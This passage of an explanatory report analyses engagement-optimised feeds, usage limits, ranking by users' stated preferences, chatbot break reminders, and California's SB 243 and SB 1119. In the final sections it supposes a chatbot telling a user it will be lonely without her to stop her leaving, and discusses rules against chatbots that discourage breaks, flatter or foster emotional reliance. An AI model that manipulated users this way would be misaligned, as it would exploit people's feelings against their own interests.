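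Her session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. With q at 0.8, she has a one-in-five chance of losing interest after each video, so it lasts five. Each of these gives her v but costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. After that she stays only as long as each video hooks her, which adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. These give her nothing and still cost her W each. Adding the two parts gives:

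Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to Anna = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising either q or p makes the session longer. But as long as v is greater than W, raising q increases the value and raising p reduces it.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is zero. Anna watches five videos and gains 5. The company then tests two new versions of the feed, which look equally good if judged only by session length, because each doubles her session to ten videos. One version raises q to 0.9 by holding her interest for longer, and she gains 10. The other raises p to 5/6, which adds five videos she doesn't want, and her gain falls to zero.

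If the company raised p any further, Anna would expect to lose by opening the app, so she would go from watching ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only the pull, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a gain of zero. This may explain why heavy users sometimes delete an app abruptly.

### Two feeds with equal engagement

A feed can also leave Anna worse off than if she got nothing from it. In the next example, v is still 2 and W is still 1, but she has a gardening feed and a gossip feed.

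| | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.875 | 2/3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | +6 |
| Gossip | 0.5 | 8/9 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −6 |

Engagement is identical, but the values are exactly opposite. The gossip videos are as good to the user as the gardening ones while she wants them, but she wants only two gossip videos.

Anna would never open the gossip feed if she foresaw the loss, so the comparison applies only to visits she makes. She might follow a link from a friend, which in the model bypasses her decision to open the app. In real life she might also underestimate the feed's pull, as the gym members underestimated their own bias, but the model assumes she doesn't.

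### Breaks, limits and different content

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as another item in the feed, with little pull, little value and little chance of satisfying the user's interest. Adding reminders to the feed averages their properties with those of the videos. Suppose every tenth item, on average, is a break that has no pull or value and leaves Anna's interest intact. For the gossip feed, p falls from 8/9 to 0.8, v falls from 2 to 1.8 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The table gives the results for both feeds, along with those for a hard limit of two videos and for content with less pull.

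| | Gardening: items, value | Gossip: items, value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, +6 | 10, −6 |
| One item in ten is a break | 10.4, +5.6 | 6.2, −2.2 |
| Hard limit of two videos | 2.0, +1.8 | 1.9, +1.1 |
| Content with p reduced to 1/2 | 9, +7 | 3, +1 |

The breaks barely affect the gardening feed, where Anna usually wants to continue anyway, but they shorten the gossip session by more than a third. The hard limit turns the gossip feed into a small gain but removes most of the gardening feed's value. The limit looks equally successful on both feeds if it is judged only by time saved.

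Only the change of content makes both feeds better. But that row applies only if the company can reduce the pull without making the videos worse. Often it can't. For example, a funny presenter may make a science video both harder to leave and more worth watching. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when pull and value rise together, some pull can be good for the user. So they advise companies to find out what kind of content they have before deciding how much to rely on engagement.

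Other interface changes also alter the pull. Autoplay raises it by making it less likely that the deliberate system will regain control. So can a longer list of suggestions. If each suggested video has a 20 per cent chance of tempting Anna, the chance that at least one of five will do so is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

A longer list also gives her deliberate system more to choose from, so the best length depends on the content.

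A company can misread engagement even when the content isn't very tempting. Anna may need a five-minute video on fixing a tap and be shown a ten-part series that eventually explains it. She stays interested throughout, but each part is worth less to her than the short video would be. A time limit would make this worse, because she might run out of minutes before reaching the answer. To fix the problem, the company needs to change the ranking.

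### What could a recommender learn from a limit?

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they do spend. In the gossip example, Anna would ask for two videos and watch ten, which would reveal a strong pull. A limit she sets for herself is a rough answer to the same question. They also suggest tracking how many people choose to add breaks. If the number rises while a company is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. If people often leave straight after a break, that also suggests a strong pull.

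These are proposals, but a company could build them into an ordinary ranking formula by subtracting points from posts likely to take someone past their limit. In the earlier example with X's 2023 weights, the political remark scored 0.715 and the cousin's photo 0.49. Suppose the remark has a 6 per cent chance of taking Anna past her limit, the photo has a 1 per cent chance, and the penalty is five times that probability. The remark then scores 0.415 and the photo 0.44, so the photo ranks first.

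The data would be poor at first, because so few people set limits for themselves. A limit also records how long Anna wants to watch, but not what she wants to see. If she goes over her limit watching her sister's videos, she may be happy that she did, and the penalty would hide the posts she values most.

Dismissed reminders are an even riskier training signal. Anna may dismiss one because the next video is worth watching or because she can't resist it. A recommender that counted all viewing after a dismissal as success would learn to favour whatever makes her break her limit.

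Software that learns when people need a break may still be serving engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed an algorithm that decides when to interrupt each user. In their model, viewing uses up a person's interest and a pause lets it recover. The algorithm does not change the underlying recommender. People might well enjoy the breaks, but the algorithm times them to maximise interactions over the long run. On partly simulated data, it clearly outperformed alternatives that optimised for the short term.

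### Separating temptation from lasting value

A recommender that served reflective preferences would need to estimate how tempting each item is and how valuable it is. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar and colleagues propose a way to do this by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They call an item's lasting value enrichment, u, and its immediate appeal temptation, v, which is not the v in the previous model. A person's choices and ratings both mix the two:

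Choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

Rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The key assumption is that f is larger than c, because people think more about lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, and a documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. Only an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 fit both scores. In practice c and f are also unknown, so the software has to estimate them along with enrichment and temptation from many people's choices and ratings.

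Recommending the item with the most enrichment would often fail, because people may ignore it, as happened with the unwatched DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*. The best recommendation also depends on what the person would do instead. The invented example below uses the same c. In both cases the alternative has a choice score of 5, so Anna watches the recommended video only if its choice score is above 5.

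| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment she gets if the alternative is gambling (0) | Enrichment she gets if the alternative is studying (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gossip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |

If Anna would otherwise gamble, the best recommendation is popular science, which is tempting enough to keep her from gambling. If she would otherwise study, the best recommendation is the documentary, because she will ignore it and study. Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the best item one round at a time is the best overall strategy, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative is available in each round.

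The method requires four kinds of data: what the platform recommended, what the person chose, how they rated it, and how worthwhile their alternatives are on average. Platforms already have the first two and often some of the third. Anwar and colleagues suggest short surveys for the fourth. A daily limit might also help with the fourth, since Anna indicates when she sets a 30-minute limit that she would rather be doing something else after half an hour.

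In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than four simpler recommenders, including ones that ranked by clicks or by ratings. It also outperformed them when it estimated users' preferences from past data. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so these tests show that the method works if the theory is right.

A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data didn't show which films had been recommended to people, so the researchers simulated the recommendations. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, estimated temptation with their own model and treated those estimates as the true values. The method again performed best, but no real person chose a film from its recommendations. Anwar and colleagues also say that it suits YouTube and Netflix, where people pick from a list, better than Instagram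 or X, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

### Would a limited feed get better or worse?

A limit could change what people see even if companies leave the ranking objective alone. One prediction is that people will see only the most compelling posts. Under X's 2023 weights, the political remark from the earlier example ranks first, the holiday photo second and the mortgage explainer third. If Anna has time for only two posts, she won't see the explainer. The average post she sees is then more engaging and perhaps less useful, even though the software has not changed. A company might also try to make up for the lost minutes by making the remaining ones more engaging.

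The opposite prediction is that a time limit will give platforms a reason to recommend better videos. If Anna will use her whole half-hour anyway, TikTok can't get more minutes from her that day by making the videos harder to leave, but it can still gain by making her want to come back tomorrow.

Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a more addictive service is less attractive to join but harder to put down, gives some theoretical support to both. A single platform has no reason to make its service addictive for a user with very little time, because she spends all of it there anyway. When several platforms share her limited time, each can still take minutes from the others, so they choose more addictive designs than a single platform would, although a tighter limit may still reduce how addictive they are.

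The limit in this model covers all platforms together, like a single limit Anna sets on her phone. Separate limits for each app could work differently. If Anna limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour each per evening and always used both hours in full, neither could take time from the other. Platforms would then have less reason to make their feeds more compelling than they do under a shared limit, though this is an inference from the model, not one of its results.

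No public experiment appears to have tested either prediction. A company could test them by giving randomly chosen users a limit and comparing the videos it recommends to them with those it recommends to everyone else. Meta's settlement may offer a rougher test, because its limits end at 18 while personalised ranking continues. If Meta let researchers compare the feeds of users just under and just over 18, they could look for a sudden change in content. They would have to separate the effect of the time limit from that of the other teenage protections that also end at 18.

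## Can a feed be ranked by what users endorse?

Several large platforms already rank feeds partly by what users say they want. In the most direct experiment, people felt better off with recommendations based on what they would ideally like to read, but they were less likely to choose the recommended article. Nobody seems to have published a long test of a large platform that ranks mainly by what users say they want on reflection, so we don't know whether the benefit would last.

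### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

A company could defend engagement optimisation by arguing that people engage with what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, with 806 American adults who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

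Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

The ranked timeline did a little better overall, which suggests that engagement is at least some guide to what people want. But Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and this extra time evidently came with political tweets they would rather not have seen.

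Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. People were bound to like this feed better, because their own answers determined the ranking. The researchers couldn't know in advance how its content would differ from that of Twitter's ranking. It was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier.

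However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics. Some users would endorse that on reflection, but others might be dismayed to learn that their answers had this effect.

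A small change to the method reduced the problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other side, people saw much less hostile content and no more content from their own side. Designers who broke ties this way would be adding a value of their own, but only where the user had expressed no preference between two tweets.

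The feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. X can choose from far more posts, which might include civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read. But X would have to predict people's answers, whereas the researchers already had them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged each tweet straight after reading it, which allows only fairly brief reflection.

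### Recommending what people would ideally read

The answers can be predicted, at least for news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated how much they *actually* wanted to read it and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

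In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts. For most of them, one of the two models then recommended an article they had not seen, while a control group got a random article. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one. Whatever they chose, they then read the recommended article and rated it.

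The table compares the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Except in the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
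| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

This is the clearest evidence that a recommender can learn what people endorse and serve it to them. It also suggests that companies might lose less than the clicks imply, because people said they would pay more for the service based on ideal preferences and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

But the ratings come from people who had to read the article, and on a real feed they could skip it. As Anwar and colleagues argue in their model of temptation, a worthwhile recommendation does nothing for someone who ignores it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the bottom of the scale, 1, means no benefit, and people who turn down an article gain nothing. The average benefit per recommendation is then

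Actual preferences: 0.52 × (3.20 − 1) = 1.14

Ideal preferences: 0.40 × (3.91 − 1) = 1.16

The two are practically equal. The same sum for time well spent gives 1.49 for actual preferences and 1.30 for ideal ones, so the recommender that served actual preferences scores higher. Rating scales don't really support arithmetic this precise, and someone who skips an article may do something better instead. Still, a feed built on ideal preferences probably has to make worthwhile content fairly tempting, or people won't look at it.

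The experiment also has a weakness that better recommendations couldn't fix. People may describe their tastes as more serious than they are, and someone who has just read personal finance tips may feel obliged to report being better off. Khambatta and colleagues asked for this judgement right after one article. They did not check a month later whether anyone had used the tips or actually returned to the service.

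### How a survey answer gets into the ranking

Companies can use people's opinions of posts in the kind of recommender they already have. They can ask a small random sample of users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. The recommender then adds this prediction to the post's ranking score, just as it adds a predicted like or reply.

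*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were already using predicted survey answers in ranking. YouTube has described its method publicly, and Facebook and Instagram have confirmed that they predict survey answers too.

The survey's weight determines whether it affects what people see. The table shows Anna's three posts again, with their scores under X's 2023 weights. To each score, it adds an invented probability that she would call the post worth her time, multiplied by each of three possible weights in turn.

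| Post | Chance she calls it worth her time | Engagement score | Survey weight 0.5 | Survey weight 1 | Survey weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative political remark | 0.2 | 0.715 | 0.815 | 0.915 | 1.115 |
| Cousin's holiday photo | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| Explainer on mortgages | 0.8 | 0.235 | 0.635 | 1.035 | 1.835 |

With a weight of 0.5, the order stays the same, even though the company could truthfully say it takes people's opinions into account. A weight of 1 puts the photo first, and the post Anna values most comes first only at a weight of 2. Outsiders can't tell which of these a company has chosen unless they know the weights.

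The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose Anna finds half of all posts worthwhile, and the software sorts posts into two equal piles by how likely she is to find them worthwhile. With a correlation of 0.2, she would find 60 per cent of the higher-ranked pile worthwhile and 40 per cent of the other. This improvement over chance would add up over thousands of posts, but the software would still put four in ten posts in the wrong pile.

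Better software could fix only part of this problem, because the survey answers are unreliable. They change with the wording of the question. For example, people can say they like a post without saying it is good for the world. Several experts had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, presumably because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. One YouTube survey tried to avoid this by offering options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

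Companies also choose which question to ask. Some companies at the workshop had tried different wordings until the answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. This is sensible for catching spam, but it makes the survey a less independent record of what users want. According to the workshop summary, a company could even look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change to the ranking.

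Asking about a single post has another limitation, especially for people who want to use an app less. Anna might say each of 60 videos was worth her time and still regret the two hours she spent watching them. Some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one, which comes much closer to the judgement people make when they set a usage limit. By then Anna knows how the evening affected her, including her sleep. But one answer about a two-hour session doesn't show which of the 60 videos were responsible for her regret.

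### Does it cost the company anything?

Ranking by something other than engagement usually reduces use at first and may increase it later. The evidence is better for quality ratings, which score a post the same way for everyone, than for surveys of what each user wants.

When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its software classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the level in the comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment by removing some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4 per cent more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than other users.

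Companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launching it, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Given these figures, a test that short could easily have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to drop its protection against clickbait.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with better long-term retention, but the workshop's experts knew of no clear public evidence of this. Using these predictions in ranking does seem to change what users see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

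Showing that people end up more satisfied is much harder. The experts agreed that most ranking changes affect satisfaction with a platform too little to measure reliably, and even large changes usually shift general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. One of the platforms had found that narrower aims, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact with strangers, work better. An experiment that finds no gain in wellbeing is therefore weak evidence against a new ranking method, but a company that claims a gain would need a very large experiment to prove it.

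Retention is also hard to use as a test of whether a feed serves what users want on reflection, because someone who wants to spend less of her evenings on the app might return less often if the feed served her well.

### Letting people steer

Companies can also let users change the ranking themselves. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows people the topics it associates with them and lets them add or remove some. In June 2026 Instagram extended the tool to the main feed, though people couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month the company was trying to make the tool easier to find, for example by letting people open it by dragging down the home screen. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas "might not work" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

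Instagram does not appear to have published how many people use the tool or how it changes their feeds. Elsewhere, few people use controls over ranking, as with usage limits. Most platforms at the workshop estimated that at most a few per cent of users used any beyond following accounts. One platform had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through methods such as prompts and more visible buttons. Defaults also matter as much as they do for usage limits. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

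Meta has published a better test of whether such controls improve a feed. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system that they tried on adults in the United States and Canada for several months. When someone gives feedback on a post, a language model suggests specific reasons as buttons, such as a sub-topic or style the person may dislike. The system keeps a written profile of what each person has asked for. Another model compares candidate posts with the profile, removes those that clash with it and ranks the rest by a blend of two scores:

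Final score = α × match with stated preferences + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

If α is 0, the person's requests don't affect the order, and if α is 1, engagement doesn't affect it. Meta's researchers did not publish the value they used.

With the full system, people dismissed 1.7 per cent fewer posts and disliked 2.7 per cent fewer. A separate group got the new buttons without the new ranking. They clicked the buttons more than people had clicked the old ones, but they did not dismiss or dislike significantly fewer posts, so the feed improved only when the software used the preferences people stated.

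The study also shows that the old ranking had captured little of what people explicitly asked for. Meta already predicted how likely people were to tap "Show Less" on a post. These predictions were almost the same for posts that clashed with people's requests as for posts that matched them and, if anything, slightly higher for the matching posts (0.208, against 0.199 for clashing posts, comparing the highest tenth of each).

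The gains are small, though they may be averages that include many people who never used a feedback button. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few people give explicit feedback and that the rest mostly get the ordinary ranking. A fall in dislikes also doesn't show that people endorse their feeds.

### Turning the ranking off

A chronological feed is the simplest control. In December 2026, Instagram is introducing one for American teenagers, as Meta's settlement requires. According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), parents who supervise an account can make it the default. Teenagers who choose it can still open the recommended feed.

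The option could reduce use more than many time limits have. When researchers switched random groups of adults to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by about 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the next three months. In TikTok's test of a 60-minute limit, teenagers' use of the app fell by 1.4 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the apps and ages differ and the adults could not simply switch back, but it suggests that a feed's ranking can affect time spent more than an interruption does.

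People may spend less time on a chronological feed because they are bored, not because they find it more worthwhile. In the same experiment, the chronological feed also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, because the usual ranking includes quality checks as well as engagement. Partly for this reason, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from researchers and technologists, calls the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false one.

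On Bluesky, a smaller social network, people can build their own feeds or use someone else's. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes tools, such as Graze and SkyFeed, that let people build feeds without writing software. Only a small fraction of users on such platforms build one. Low uptake matters less for feeds than for time limits, because thousands of people can use a feed that one person built. But someone who chooses a ready-made gardening feed has chosen a subject, and may still spend longer reading it than they want to.

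### Compass: asking people while they scroll

Most controls require people to leave the feed, open a settings page and remember to return when their interests change. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to avoid this with *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. If Anna watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass asks whether she wants to avoid video games. If she has asked for science facts and a video might not fit that request, it asks whether she meant to include videos like it. It also occasionally summarizes what she has been watching.

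Compass then changes the feed without help from YouTube. When fewer than 6 per cent of the videos in the feed over a 48-hour period match something Anna asked for, Compass opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them as if it were her. YouTube's recommender treats this as ordinary engagement and should start to recommend more of the same. If the recommender responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos on subjects she wants to avoid.

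The method leaves the usual objective of YouTube's recommender in place. It turns Anna's considered requests into simulated clicks and views, the only form in which they are sure to affect its recommendations. If this works, an engagement-based recommender can serve some stated preferences when someone changes the behaviour it learns from.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people, who used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had a simpler one where they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or adjust the feed again.

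| Outcome | Full Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what people asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All four differences are statistically significant despite the small sample. The gap in refinements stands out because the seven people with the simpler version made only one in total. One of them forgot the tool existed and called it "out of sight, out of mind". This supports the idea that many people ignore controls because the controls are somewhere else.

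The other results are weaker. People with full Compass were not significantly more likely to feel their time was well spent, and they did not see significantly fewer videos of the kinds they wanted to avoid. The gap in matching videos also narrowed over the five sessions, so a longer study might have found a smaller difference. The study did not include a comparison with ordinary YouTube Shorts, since even the simpler version adjusted the feed once when people entered a preference.

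Many of the preferences may also not have been reflective. People asked for subjects such as Beatles history, New York restaurants and the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*, often because a related video had just appeared. They rarely mentioned compulsive use or the pace of the feed. Their requests were reasonable, but a person can get the videos she asked for and still stay up too late watching them. The participants were mostly students recruited through personal contacts, and they used computers, although people mainly watch short videos on phones.

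### Who answers, and for how long?

Ranking by endorsement depends on people continuing to answer questions, and most don't. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys even on a news service built for research. It also reports almost no known published work on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time.

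People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a tenth of users answer, and they are mostly people who enjoy thinking about what they read. A model trained on their answers might recommend long documentaries to everyone else. Sending questions at random prevents the keenest users from volunteering the most answers, but other users can still ignore the questions.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies often use surveys to measure how users feel in general rather than to rank posts directly, because the answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. The workshop reported that five of seven platforms used surveys in ranking. Both findings can be true if the largest companies are the exception, since they have enough users to collect many answers while rarely bothering any one person.

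Outside researchers can now run longer trials without a platform's cooperation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension re-ranked or replaced posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the analysis to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as reliable news or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value.

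Hostility between the parties fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about 20 seconds. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing did not detectably change. The researchers had chosen what to promote, so the trial did not test what users endorse. It does show that content can be a little better for society without being better for the person reading it.

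The same method could rank posts by each person's own stated preferences, which would be a much stronger test than a ten-day study of 15 people. The test would still exclude the mobile apps, which the extension could not change, and it would work mainly with the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected. The final survey also got only 3,739 responses, compared with 16,823 at sign-up, although the researchers found no sign that people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

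Companies could fill both gaps, and *Better Feeds* proposes requiring them to. Platforms would have to withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the overall results of the comparison, and let an independent auditor check them. Most platforms currently run such comparisons for no longer than three months. Platforms would also have to disclose their ranking weights, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they judge the teams that build the recommender. An outsider could use the weights to tell whether a survey could change the order of Anna's three posts.

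The Knight-Georgetown Institute also wants every platform to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and to make such a feed the default for minors. A platform that doesn't know enough about what minors find valuable would have to show them a feed without personalisation. This goes further than Meta's settlement, which keeps the personalised feed as the default. The term "long-term value" is a weak point, because a company could define it as how many people are still using the app a year later. If the company published its measure, people could at least see that choice and debate whether users would endorse staying on an app for a year.

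## Do AI chatbots' break reminders repeat the pattern?

Chatbot break reminders partly repeat the pattern. ChatGPT's reminders are as easy to dismiss as those on social media, and its maker, OpenAI, announced them without any figures on whether they help. But a chatbot writes its own replies, so a company can train it to let people leave, which a time limit can't make a feed do. OpenAI itself is the source of the little evidence that such training works.

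### From reminders to a ban

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) shows a message that appears during long sessions and asks whether this is a good time for a break. It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder is a soft limit because users can tap "Keep chatting" and continue. A tap on "This was helpful" is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the chat helped or that the reminder did.

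People don't have to turn on OpenAI's reminders, so the reminders avoid the low adoption that held back Instagram's Take a Break. To judge whether they work, it would be useful to know how often people tap "Keep chatting" and whether people who see reminders stop sooner than similar people who don't. OpenAI's announcement includes neither figure. The company promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", but people may ignore reminders that don't bother them.

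In August 2026 the company launched a version for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it but again gives no figures on use or effect. Teenagers get the reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* adds that the reminders will tell teenagers that they are talking to an AI, which doesn't need a prompt reply. That message suits a chatbot because people may feel rude leaving a conversation, but not closing a feed.

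Teenagers and parents can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, a teenager can get out of a parent's settings by unlinking the two accounts, but the parent is told. Quiet Hours that a teenager sets for herself would be a commitment device if she couldn't cancel them once they had started. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether she can cancel them.

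Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went much further. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day. Fortune (2025) reported that the limit would shrink until open-ended chat ended by 25 November. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also gives that date for when under-18s lost access to open-ended chat. The Kentucky Attorney General objects that under-18s kept access to other features, such as Stories.

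A cap that falls to zero within four weeks closes a service, so it can't show whether a moderate limit helps. It is also unclear what the ban cost the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, hoping to complete a sale by early December and planning to shut the platform if it received no workable bid. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which is too vague to show how much the loss of teenage chat mattered.

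### California's two laws

California made break reminders compulsory with SB 243, a law signed in October 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* describes it as the first American state law to regulate "companion chatbots", roughly AI systems that reply in a human-like way, can meet someone's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A minor could therefore chat from 7pm to 9:45pm without the law requiring a reminder.

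SB 243 will also produce little evidence about whether reminders work. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but the bill's text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), limits those reports to crisis referrals and procedures for handling suicidal conversations.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from using engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. Legislators dropped that requirement from the final law but kept the break reminder.

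In September 2026 California returned to the subject with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips. The table compares the two laws' rules for minors, using GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) for the text of the newer law.

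| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of these rules | January 2026 | July 2027 |
| Time | A reminder every three hours | One hour a session, two hours a day |
| Who can override it | The minor, by carrying on | Only a parent |
| Notifications and memory of past chats | No rule | Off unless a parent changes the setting |
| The chatbot's replies | Measures against sexually explicit content | Also measures against discouraging breaks, excessive flattery, simulated romance and encouraging emotional reliance |

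The one-hour limit may be weak because SB 1119 doesn't define a "single continuous usage session", so a company might let Leo start another hour after a very short pause. The two-hour daily limit is firmer. Unlinking his account from his father's wouldn't remove it, because nobody can change the defaults unless a parent's account is linked. But the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so Leo could switch to another's.

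SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors but sets no later date for this, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January. The three-hour reminder may therefore stop being compulsory six months before the stricter limits begin.

OpenAI supported the new law and wrote to the governor that the bill "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media". Yet the bill's daily limit is the same two hours that Meta accepted for Instagram and Facebook. OpenAI's distinction makes more sense for the bill's rules on flattery and romance, which concern what a chatbot writes.

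### Replies that prolong or end a conversation

A feed ranks other people's posts. To help Anna stop, TikTok can interrupt her or choose different videos. A chatbot writes its own replies, and their wording affects whether she keeps chatting.

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that she is going to bed. It could wish her good night, offer to tell her one more thing, or reply that it will be lonely without her. A break reminder five minutes earlier will do little good if the chatbot then talks her out of leaving, and she may not need the reminder if it simply says good night.

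If the user is a child, SB 1119's rule against discouraging breaks would probably cover the remark about loneliness. The offer of one more thing is harder to classify. It could be a way to keep her chatting, or the last step of a maths problem that she would be annoyed to leave unfinished. A company that trained its chatbot never to make such offers would lose the useful ones too.

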